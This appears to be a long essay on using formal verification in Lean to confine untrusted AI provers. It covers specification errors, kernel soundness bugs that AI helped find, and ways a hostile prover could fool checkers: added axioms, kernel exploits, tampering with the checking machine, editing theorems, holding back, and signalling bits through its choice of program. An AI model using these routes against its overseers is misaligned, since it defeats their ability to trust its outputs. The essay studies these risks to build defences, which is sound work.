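In 1994 Professor Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided numbers incorrectly. The chip found each digit of the answer using a lookup table that was missing some entries. According to Tom's Hardware's *30-year-old Pentium FDIV bug tracked down in the silicon*, Intel estimated that a user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years, while IBM estimated once every 24 days. IBM stopped selling Pentium machines. Intel eventually agreed to replace the chips, at a cost of $475 million.

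Intel blamed a faulty script that had left five entries out of the chip's division table. Ken Shirriff, who examined the chip under a microscope for *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), found 16 missing entries, of which five cause errors, and traced them to a mathematical mistake in the definition of the table. If he is right, comparing the circuit with its intended table would have missed the error, because the table itself was wrong, and engineers would have had to check that the circuit divided correctly.

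Money was a large part of why Intel turned to formal methods. In *Intel's Successes with Formal Methods*, Harrison (2003) said that Intel was increasing production of new chips much faster than before, so a bug like those of the past might cost even more. In *Floating-Point Verification*, Harrison (2005) reported that the number of bugs in Intel's processor designs had grown fourfold over three generations. AMD, a rival chip maker, had been verifying its arithmetic hardware for more than 15 years when *Formal Verification of an Iterative Low-Power x86 Floating-Point Multiplier with Redundant Feedback* (2011) appeared. Its engineers used a theorem prover for the multiplier and a commercial model checker for a separate task involving division and square roots.

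By 2017 all the major chip manufacturers used formal analysis on such hardware, according to the *Report of the HPC Correctness Summit* (2017). Intel had largely stopped using simulation to test the critical arithmetic units of its Core i7 processor. Arithmetic is a favourable case, though, because a published standard defines the right answer for every input. Engineers still run large numbers of randomised tests on whole chips.

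### Why Spectre escaped the proofs

A processor's *instruction set* defines what each instruction does to the registers and memory that a program can access. It leaves out most of the hardware that makes the processor fast, such as the cache, a small store of recently used data. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that use this hardware to steal secrets.

Murray and van Oorschot illustrate the problem with two lines of code that check that a position i lies inside a list and then read entry i. A fast processor predicts that i is valid and reads the entry before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, it discards what it read. Under the rules of the instruction set, the forbidden read never happened, but it has changed the contents of the cache. If the read fetched a secret value and the processor used it to choose its next read, an attacker can work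 out the secret by timing which data now loads quickly.

A proof at the level of the instruction set remains valid after an attack that exploits caches or speculative execution, because it describes a machine that has neither. Murray and van Oorschot examine a set of proofs about whether programs on ARM processors can leak information to each other. The underlying model includes only registers, physical memory and a few other details, so the proofs implicitly assume an attacker who cannot measure time.

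Researchers had stated this limit openly. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs about its code. *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, published before Spectre, notes that its proof does not cover the fine-grained timing of the hardware. According to the project's page *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the hardware model includes every relevant channel, and the developers write that they know this is untrue.

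The remedy is to put more of the processor into the model. Daniel, Bognar and colleagues (2023) designed a formal processor model, ProSpeCT, with a proof that covers all known Spectre attacks on programs that follow a strict rule for handling secrets. But *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) warns that abstract models tend to overlook small structures in real chips, including buffers that attackers have exploited, so it checks the detailed design from which engineers build the chip. Progress is slow, and in November 2025 Liang was still working on one step towards a proof that seL4's defences against timing leaks are effective (*Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*).

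The chip designs met the requirements people had written, but a requirement about time was missing. Nobody could have found the omission by checking the existing proofs more carefully.

### Programs that no checker can certify

Some limits on checking are mathematical, so better models will not remove them. Rice's theorem, from 1953, applies to any property of what a program does, rather than how its code looks, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

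The reason is Turing's halting problem. Suppose an algorithm could predict whether any program eventually stops. Someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, so no such algorithm can exist. Suppose instead that a checker could tell whether any program ever performs a forbidden action, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. Take any program M, and write a new program that runs M and then opens the safe. The new program is safe exactly when M never stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

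Pérez-Acle goes beyond Rice's theorem by proving that some safe programs have no machine-checkable certificate of their safety, not even one that nobody has a reliable way to find. Every unsafe program does have a certificate, namely the number of steps after which it opens the safe. If every safe program had one as well, a machine could search for both kinds at once and would eventually find one, which would decide every case and contradict Rice's theorem. Two other requirements are that a program keep a secret out of its output and that it eventually answer every request. For each of these, no system of certificates can cover all the programs that meet the requirement, or even all those that violate it.

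Pérez-Acle describes the ingredients as classical and illustrates them with example programs. One short program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that no such number exists. The program passed every test up to a million steps, but certifying it would require proving the conjecture. Another program searches for its own safety certificate and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound checker can never certify this program, so the program never opens the safe and is therefore safe, despite having no certificate.

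Whether a program does something within a time limit is decidable, because a checker can run the program until the limit. Pérez-Acle shows that no checker can always be right and also be much faster than this, since a program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts. This weakens Tegmark and Omohundro's appeal to the finite number of states in a computer, since a machine with just 300 bits of memory has 2^300 states, too many to check one by one.

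A sound checker never accepts an unsafe program, but it rejects some safe ones, as proof-carrying code does when a program arrives without a proof. A crude check can reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine of a simple kind and accepted only those containing no forbidden operation. This rule accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

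### Designing systems so that they can be verified

In response to arguments from the halting problem, Steve Omohundro says that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software because they can design each system so that its safety can be proved. Lean already works partly this way. It accepts a function that adds the numbers from n down to 0 because the argument shrinks with every call, so the function must stop. A programmer who wants to search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture can set a fixed upper limit so that the search must stop too.

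I think this reply succeeds against both Rice's theorem and Pérez-Acle's result, which are about all programs and don't prevent anyone from proving properties of well-chosen ones. It doesn't show that the well-chosen programs will do everything people need, which depends on engineering and cost.

However, Omohundro made the point in answer to a different objection. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect code would leave about 80% of the risk.

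Dickson is even more pessimistic about biology. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell. Even with a proof about a DNA synthesizer, a buyer could not easily tell whether their machine matched the one in the proof.

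A commenter objected that the proposals Dickson criticises ask for something narrower, such as a synthesizer that cannot make certain pathogens. The objection is fair, and it shows why people should apply the four questions to individual claims. It is easy to state and check the claim that a sequence matches nothing on a given list, but not the claim that the sequence is harmless. A list also offers no protection against a pathogen missing from it.

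Omohundro replied to Dickson that physicists already have complete laws for everyday phenomena, and that engineers have formal models built on them. Another commenter countered that engineers choose their approximations case by case, relying constantly on experiments, and that nobody could predict the details of how water freezes from the basic equations alone. Even if Omohundro is right about the laws, they supply only the formal language, and the check would still be infeasible for anything as large as a cell.

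Software has a similar boundary. One commenter, a self-described enthusiast for proof-carrying code, thought a programmer could prove that a controller never runs two motors in opposite directions. But he saw no way to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database through a harmless-looking series of requests, because the checker does not have that database's code. When critics pressed him, Omohundro said his focus was infrastructure: software without security holes, cryptography that resists mathematical attack, and hardware that does not leak signals. Software and cryptography do well on the four questions where engineers control the whole design. Leak-free hardware is harder because the proof must cover every signal an attacker could measure.

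## Writing the statement that has to be proved

A proof guarantees only its statement. Lean's kernel checks every step of the proof, but not whether the statement is the one people intended. It would accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 under the name "RiemannHypothesis". Confining an AI to proofs therefore shifts much of the risk to the statement. A statement that is too weak will let useless work pass, and one that is too strong can't be proved.

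### Specifying a file compressor

The main theorem in the zlib experiment is that d(c(x)) = x for every file x, where c is the compressor, d is the decompressor, and a file is a string of bits.

Functions that change nothing satisfy this requirement, and so does a compressor that doubles the size of every file by writing each bit twice. The requirement ensures that no data is lost, but not that files get smaller, which is the purpose of compression.

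The statement can't be repaired by requiring that c(x) always be shorter than x, because no program can meet that requirement. There are 2^n files of n bits, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^(n-1) = 2^n - 1 shorter files, including the empty one. For n = 3, eight files would have only seven possible compressed versions, so at least two files would share a compressed version, and d could return only one of them.

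An impossible requirement does more harm as an assumption than as a goal. An AI that tries to meet it will fail, but an AI that assumes it can prove anything, because anything follows from a contradiction. For example, if a proof about a backup program assumes a lossless compressor that shrinks every file, the AI could prove that the backup never fails, or that 0 = 1, and Lean would accept the proof.

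The same kind of counting limits how much compression people can ask for, because fewer than one in 512 files of any given length can shrink by ten bits or more. Compressors are useful because the files people keep are full of patterns, so the specification has to name some patterns. One way is to require c to do about as well as a simple reference compressor, R. Here R replaces each run of identical bits with the bit itself and a 32-bit count of the run's length. It turns a million zeros into 33 bits, but it makes a file of alternating bits 33 times as long.

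The specification can now require that c(x) be at most one bit longer than the shorter of x and R(x). The function that changes nothing fails on the million zeros. A real program can meet the requirement by keeping the shorter of the two and adding one bit in front to record which it kept.

So far the specification covers only compressed files that c produced. An attacker can write one by hand, and in this format a single 33-bit entry can stand for a run of more than four billion bits. To stop a small file from filling the disk, people can require d to report an error instead of returning more than L bits. They then have to limit the original requirement to files of at most L bits, because d can no longer restore longer ones. A compressor that took a century would still meet the specification, so they also need to limit the number of steps.

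| Requirement | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| d(c(x)) = x for every file x of up to L bits | Losing or altering data |
| c(x) is at most one bit longer than x | Making some files much bigger |
| c(x) is at most one bit longer than R(x) | Leaving every file unchanged |
| On any input, d returns at most L bits or an error | A tiny hostile file that fills the disk |
| c and d finish within a stated number of steps | Taking a century over one file |

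An untrusted author could still make the compressor do slightly worse on files that mention a particular company, and an eavesdropper who saw only the sizes of encrypted files could then pick those files out. People can remove this freedom by requiring c to give exactly the same output as a slow, readable program, so that the AI contributes only speed. Chip makers do something similar when they compare a circuit with its golden design.

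R is also a low standard, because counting runs barely compresses ordinary text. Good compression is easier to measure on real files than to define, so people can use a proof to ensure that no data is lost and a benchmark to judge performance. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how AI agents sped up the Lean version of zlib this way, with the proof rechecked after every change. In one benchmark it compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, against 5.77 for a version in Rust, although other libraries were faster still. The benchmark needs some protection too, because a compressor could contain copies of the test files and replace each with a short code, and the theorem that it loses nothing would still hold.

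Lorica also mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The database passed its tests. Someone could have ruled this out by requiring that data survive a restart once the database has confirmed saving it. Database users take that so much for granted that they may not think to write it down.

### Where the bugs in verified systems were

There is some evidence on how often specifications let real software down. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems with machine-checked proofs, named IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs one service on several computers, which have to follow a protocol to stay in agreement, and programmers often get these protocols wrong. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for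 protocol bugs and found none. They found 16 bugs elsewhere:

- 11 in or around the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk
- 3 in the verification tools
- 2 in the specifications

One of the specification bugs was that IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to discard repeated requests. A computer that gets no reply sends its request again, so a server may receive "add 1 to the counter" twice, and users expect it to add 1 only once. IronFleet's code did discard the repeats, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this property, and they added a comment to the code saying so. An untrusted AI working to the same specification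 could have left the feature out from the start.

The other was in a small test program for Chapar. In the program, one user uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded", and anyone who can see the post should be able to see the photo. The programmer meant to check that the photo was there but checked the post instead. The program had already confirmed what the post contained, so the check could never fail.

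The shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the environment the systems ran in. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages. Verdi's shim assumed that a request would always arrive in one piece, so a request split in two could crash the server. Counting these, 13 of the 16 bugs came from a missing or mistaken requirement or a false assumption.

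Three research prototypes are a small sample, and Fonseca and colleagues say that their focus on source code and specifications may have led them to miss bugs elsewhere. Finding no protocol bugs is still impressive, since users and developers of four unverified systems reported 12 in a single year. The proofs seem to have worked, which left the statements and assumptions as the weak points.

### Theorems that differ from their names

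A mathematical theorem usually exists in prose before anyone writes it in Lean, but its meaning can easily change in translation, as Kevin Buzzard shows in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes this in two lines of Lean, using Lean's natural numbers for a, b and c. Those include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean version is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

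This mistake made the theorem too strong to prove, and repeated failure might have led someone to notice it. A mistake that makes a theorem too weak is more dangerous because it makes the proof easier. If the author had written "n = 4" instead of "n ≥ 3", the AI would have had to prove only a case that mathematicians settled in the seventeenth century.

Lean's handling of undefined quantities can also change a statement's meaning. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives essentially this example: let n be the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, and let r = 1/(n + 1); then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. Every natural number k equals k + 0, so no such n exists and r is undefined. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. An AI can use that function to define n, get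 r = 1 and produce a proof that Lean accepts.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can decide in general whether a definition of this kind picks out a number, even if it could solve the halting problem. They conclude that no AI can always tell when it should refuse to translate a text. As with the other impossibility results about checking, people can avoid much of the difficulty, here by rejecting any definition that comes without a proof that the number exists. This will exclude some good definitions whose proofs nobody can find.

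Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of it in 2026. Buzzard reports that the file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning, and he has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

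He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence that the list includes every group it should. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and have no proof. But the proof is poor evidence that the list includes nothing extra, because a definition that was too broad would make the theorem easier to prove. In the worst case, a single entry that accidentally covered every group would make the classification trivial.

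An open conjecture lacks even that much support because it has no proof. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Lean's main library of mathematics, which humans have checked.

Sometimes the Lean code proves a different result from the one in the paper's title. Of the 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematics papers, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but readers may assume that a paper published with Lean code has a verified main result.

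In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. This is *autoformalization*, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical prose into a formal language. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who disputed the result. One of them, Jack McCarthy, looked at a book in which Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements, and wrote that he could not find a single accurate formalization. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mostly with other AI systems.

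### The Navier–Stokes dispute

An AI can also prove the right theorem in Lean by a different argument from the one it publishes in prose. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow by showing that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean version. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but found its 166 pages very hard to read.

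On 6 October, Bastounis and colleagues reported that the written and Lean versions do not match. One example is a lemma about an equation whose solution depends on a given function F. To control the solution's first m derivatives, the written proof uses the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean proof uses m + 5. The Lean lemma is weaker because it assumes more about F. Both proofs break F into waves. Solving the equation can multiply a wave of frequency k by roughly k, and the resulting waves must shrink fast enough as k grows for their sum to be finite. In two dimensions, a decay of 1/k³ is enough, which takes four extra derivatives. The Lean proof relies on an auxiliary bound with a decay of 1/k⁴, which takes five.

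The other main example is a bound on the effect of pressure. The written bound depends on the size of the difference between two flows, while the Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place. The Lean proof uses a different argument, which avoids a theorem that the written proof cites.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but argue that the Lean proof does not establish that it is right, because an AI that keeps revising until Lean accepts need not follow the original argument. They show this with the true claim that x³ - x² - x + 1 is never negative when x is at least -1. They gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof, which factored the expression as (x - 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. ChatGPT instead used the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x - 1)², and returned a valid Lean proof.

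Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy and that the team needed two weeks of detailed checking to notice it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said its models might have found two distinct proofs. In the same article, Hansen says he thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem. The two sides therefore seem to agree on most of the facts.

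The mismatch does little harm to confinement as long as people accept only the Lean theorem, because its proof uses only the weaker lemma. It becomes a problem when someone builds on a lemma from the paper, believing that Lean has checked it. They need to find the lemma in the Lean code and use that version.

People also disagree about whether OpenAI proved the right statement. Howlett (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the result seems to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a "controversial loophole". A similar complaint followed OpenAI's October claim to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, exists mathematically. Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem excludes unless the solver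 also proves further properties. The Lean code cannot settle either dispute, because both are about what counts as a solution to the prize problem.

### How to review a specification

People should review the statement before the AI tries to prove it, then lock it so that the AI cannot edit it. Otherwise, an AI that gets stuck could change the theorem to make it easier to prove.

A good start is to have two people write the formal statement separately from the same prose description, then ask the AI to prove the two versions equivalent. If one person allowed zero in Fermat's Last Theorem and the other did not, the proof would fail because 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes only the first version false. Fonseca and colleagues similarly recommend that tests of a specification come from developers who did not write it. Two people can still forget the same requirement, such as that a database should store data.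 Two copies of one AI are even more likely to miss the same thing, and Meta's experience suggests caution about letting AI systems judge each other's translations.

Reviewers should also write *sanity lemmas*, which are simple facts that must follow if the definitions are right. For the simple groups, one lemma could be that the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements. A wrong definition might pass one test by luck, but it is unlikely to pass many. Another useful lemma is that something satisfies the specification, since this catches impossible requirements. For the compressor, a program that adds one bit in front of the shorter version satisfies it. Fonseca and colleagues used a sanity lemma to check IronFleet's specification. They proved from it that a single "add 1" could leave a counter at any value, which confirmed that the specification allowed the operation to be repeated.

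The next step is to look for counterexamples. For a theorem, a program can try small values, which would immediately reveal the problem with zero in Fermat's theorem. For software, a counterexample is a bad program that passes verification. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that randomly disables pieces of a verified program and checks whether the rest still passes. It rediscovered the IronFleet problem, but when developers ran it on three different functions, it needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts.

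An AI could search more cleverly. People could ask it for the most useless program that meets the specification, and for the compressor's original requirement it would quickly return the function that changes nothing. This is a good job for an untrusted AI, because people can see that the program is useless and Lean can confirm that it meets the specification. If the AI finds no useless program, that is weaker evidence that the specification is adequate, since the AI may have held back.

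Finally, someone has to read the statement and every definition it depends on, down to a library that people have already checked, but they can skip the proof. They should look closely at places where Lean supplies a default value, such as 0 for the smallest member of an empty set, and compare each assumption with the conditions under which people will use the result. At 100 lines an hour, the definitions behind the simple-groups theorem would take about 56 hours to read. That is little time for a theorem whose proof nobody could read, but the reader has to know both Lean and the subject. Rute (2025) observes in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* that mathematicians who don't know Lean well can now often have an AI convert their proofs to Lean. Many of them will need someone else to read the definitions.

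## Checking the proof, and what the check leaves out

Once people have settled on a statement and locked it, the AI sends back a proof and they must decide whether to accept it. In The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean's developers distinguish honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to trick the user or exploit a bug. They put AI-written proofs in the malicious class if nobody has reviewed them. Nearly every proof accepted under confinement would fall into that class, because the policy is meant to spare people from reading the proofs.

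### Why the prover can stay untrusted

Lean stores a proof as one expression made of smaller pieces, and each piece has a *type*, which is the statement it proves. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

Suppose a library contains f, which proves "if A then B", g, which proves "if B then C", and a, which proves A. An AI that has to prove C can submit g(f(a)). The kernel checks the inner expression first. Since f takes a proof of A, and a is one, f(a) proves B. Since g takes a proof of B, g(f(a)) proves C. If the AI submits f(g(a)) instead, the kernel rejects it, because g takes a proof of B and a proves only A.

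A real proof can have millions of steps, but the kernel only has to check that each one follows the rules of logic, so it doesn't matter how the AI found them. People still have to trust the kernel itself, and a short kernel has less code that could contain a mistake.

Lean's kernel also handles users' definitions of new kinds of data, such as lists and trees, which makes its code longer. It checks that each definition is legitimate and generates a rule for reasoning about it. A mistake here can be as damaging as accepting pieces of a proof that don't fit together.

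### From submission to acceptance

People should first compile the proof in a *sandbox*, which cuts the code off from the rest of the machine. Compiling a Lean project runs some of the author's code, and that code can do anything an ordinary program can. Without a sandbox, or if the code escapes it, a hostile proof could take over the computer, and no later check on that computer could be trusted. People should also make sure that the compiled files include the one with the main theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists this as a separate check, since a project can compile without errors while leaving that file out.

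The next step is to look for gaps and added assumptions. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean will carry on as if the proof existed. Lean's editor shows two blue check marks beside a theorem that the kernel has accepted, but they appear even if the theorem depends on an earlier result with a gap. An author can also add a new axiom, as in this example:

```
axiom shortcut : False
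theorem surprise : 2 + 2 = 5 := False.elim shortcut
#print axioms surprise   -- 'surprise' depends on axioms: [shortcut]
```

The first line assumes a contradiction, from which anything follows, so the kernel is right to accept the second line. The third line lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including that contradiction. A sound theorem should list no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, and the third lets them pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. A "sorry" also appears in the list by name.

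The list of axioms also shows when a proof relies on the result of running compiled code, which the kernel has not checked. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof, a few lines long, that gets the blue check marks by exploiting a fault in the function Lean uses to cut up text, which is outside the kernel. The list of axioms shows that this proof relies on compiled code.

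People then replay the proof through the kernel, because a program can add a theorem to the compiled files without sending it there. The tool *comparator* guards against this. People write the statement in their own file and list the axioms they allow. Comparator compiles the AI's project in a sandbox and exports the proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it runs the data through the kernel and checks that the theorem matches the one people wrote.

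Finally, they repeat the check with a kernel somebody else wrote. Comparator can run *nanoda*, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, but the sample settings on Reservoir, Lean's package index, leave this option off. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes another kernel, written in Lean itself so that its developers can prove it correct. Their work has already exposed one bug.

The full procedure is slow, so some tools skip parts of it. Axiom Math designed *verify_proof* to handle large numbers of proofs, and the tool relies on the Lean environment behaving correctly. The company warns that a creative adversary could fool it and recommends isolated tools for untrusted code. A quick check like this is good enough while an AI tries thousands of drafts, as long as the final version goes through the full procedure.

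### Checking thirteen million lines

In August 2026, Anthropic applied the procedure to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. Two months into the review of an earlier version, a reviewer's question had exposed a gap that took Wiles a year to repair. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents translated a simplified form of Wiles's proof into Lean in 11 days, writing about six billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. The project contained no major new mathematics, unlike recent AI work on the Riemann hypothesis.

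Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports a proof with 13 million lines of code and 29,511 theorems. The agents worked on a platform that checked each theorem separately, assuming the results it relied on. When the platform marked the final theorem as proved, one agent told the team to describe it as pending until they had rechecked everything. The next morning, the team recompiled all the theorems outside the platform. A day later they compiled them as a single project, with a check that would fail if the final theorem depended on a gap or on any axiom beyond the three standard ones. They then ran two checkers, comparator and nanoda, and both accepted the proof.

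The agents made many mistakes. About an hour and a half before the end, one of them found that it had approved a false lemma during a review. Mistakes like this slowed the project, but they couldn't make the final theorem false, because the kernel would have rejected any attempted proof of the lemma.

Checking the proof was much easier than writing it, but still required a very large computer. Claude reported that compiling the project from scratch takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores with 512 GB of memory. That is about 563 hours on one core, or nearly three days on an eight-core laptop, which would run out of memory long before finishing. Buzzard writes in Xena that his own machine ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, so the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

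Borrowing a computer from Anthropic was sensible here, but if the prover were a dangerous AI with access to its developer's computers, it could tamper with the machine that checks its work. Confinement therefore requires a checking machine that the AI can't reach, and for the largest proofs that machine will be expensive.

Later changes to Lean create more work. When Anthropic moved the proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 26% of the proof files changed and 19% needed individual repairs. There was a good reason to move, because the newer version included several fixes to the kernel.

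Some mathematicians are dissatisfied even with a fully checked proof. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He argues that mathematicians come to know a result by trying to refute it and, when they fail, correcting their intuitions. People who confine AI to verifiable domains deliberately give up that kind of knowledge. The loss matters most for the theorem's statement, because someone who has struggled with a proof is more likely to notice that the theorem isn't quite the one they wanted.

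### The kernel bug of July 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's disproof was wrong, even though it had no gaps and both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it.

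De Moura explained what had happened in an August postmortem, which the forum user skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. It was a *soundness bug*, one that lets a checker accept a false theorem. The fault was in the kernel code that handles new kinds of data, not in the rules of Lean's logic. When one definition appeared inside another, the kernel built a simplified helper definition and dropped, without checking it, any argument that the stored data didn't use. A piece that didn't fit, like the a in f(g(a)), could therefore pass unnoticed, and a hostile program could use it to prove a contradiction.

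Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The developers posted a fix an hour later, and a repaired version of Lean came out the same day.

The bug posed little risk to honest proofs, because Lean's ordinary front end checks the arguments that the kernel failed to check. Only a program that sent its definition straight to the kernel could exploit it. Untrusted proofs were at greater risk, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that comparator did not protect against the bug. The Collatz disproof attracted attention because it was surprising, but a bogus proof of something mathematicians already believe might have gone unnoticed. Anyone who accepted untrusted proofs before the fix should therefore run them again.

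Nanoda accepted the disproof because of a separate bug. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and the fix came out a week before the report about Lean. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that AI models had simply become good enough to find such bugs.

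Other discoveries that summer support Breitner. On 22 July, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced a fix for a different soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. However, comparator would have caught that bug. In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find another soundness bug, and an AI agent then built two exploits for it.

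People have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, according to the Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, which asks why Lean puts so much in its kernel. In Rocq, an older system, they have found about one critical bug a year.

### How much a second kernel helps

A second kernel helps less if it shares faults with the first. Let c be the chance that both kernels have the same fault and the AI can exploit it. Let u be the chance that a given kernel has some other exploitable fault of its own. For simplicity, suppose these chances are independent. A single kernel then accepts a false proof with probability

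1 − (1 − c)(1 − u).

Two kernels can fail together because of a shared fault. If there isn't one, they can still fail if each has a fault of its own and the AI combines them, as Kumar's proof did. The probability that both accept a false proof is

c + (1 − c)u².

The release notes from that summer give a rough idea of how many faults Lean's kernel and nanoda share. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) and *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describe five faults that could let a false proof past Lean's kernel and that can be compared with nanoda. One is the Collatz bug, and another is in the software that manages the kernel's memory. Nanoda had only one of the five, a mistake in deciding whether an expression counts as a statement.

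Suppose the total risk is 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and a fifth of it is shared. Then c = 2% and u = 8%.

| Kernels | Chance that the AI can get a false proof accepted |
|---|---|
| One | 9.8% |
| Two, with a fifth of the risk shared | 2.6% |
| Three, all with the same shared fault | 2.1% |
| Two, with the same risk each but nothing shared | 1.0% |

The second kernel cuts the risk by a factor of nearly four. If the two kernels had no faults in common, the factor would be ten. Most of the remaining risk comes from the shared fault, so a third kernel with the same fault barely helps.

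A third kernel is more useful if it has different weaknesses. Lean4Lean had the Collatz bug because its developers copied that part of the design from Lean's kernel. But Lean's developers believe Lean4Lean does not have the fault that nanoda shared. If they are right, running all three kernels would have caught any proof that relied on just one of these two faults. It probably wouldn't have caught Kumar's proof with a week-old copy of nanoda, so people need to keep every checker up to date.

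Five faults are too few to estimate the shared fraction precisely. Even if they were a random sample, one shared fault in five would be consistent with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. If the share were near 70%, a second kernel would be of little use.

These percentages also apply to a version of the software as a whole, not to each theorem separately. An AI that knows about an unrepaired fault can use it repeatedly, so a thousand accepted theorems could all be worthless. The best protection is to have strong AI models attack the kernels before anyone relies on them. This is another job that suits an untrusted AI, because a proof of a contradiction is unmistakable, though again, finding nothing would prove little.

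People should keep the proofs they accept so that they can recheck them after each repair to the kernel. The provability oracle leaves no proof to recheck. If someone found a kernel bug a month later, people would have only the oracle's output of 1. They would therefore have to run several kernels inside the box during the original check.

### What an AI can convey by choosing a program

Even a perfect check leaves the AI free to choose among all the answers that pass. Suppose eight programs meet a specification and are numbered in binary from 000 to 111. An AI that submits program 101 also sends the message 101. If 2^k programs are acceptable, the AI's choice can convey k bits, whereas a yes-or-no verdict conveys at most one.

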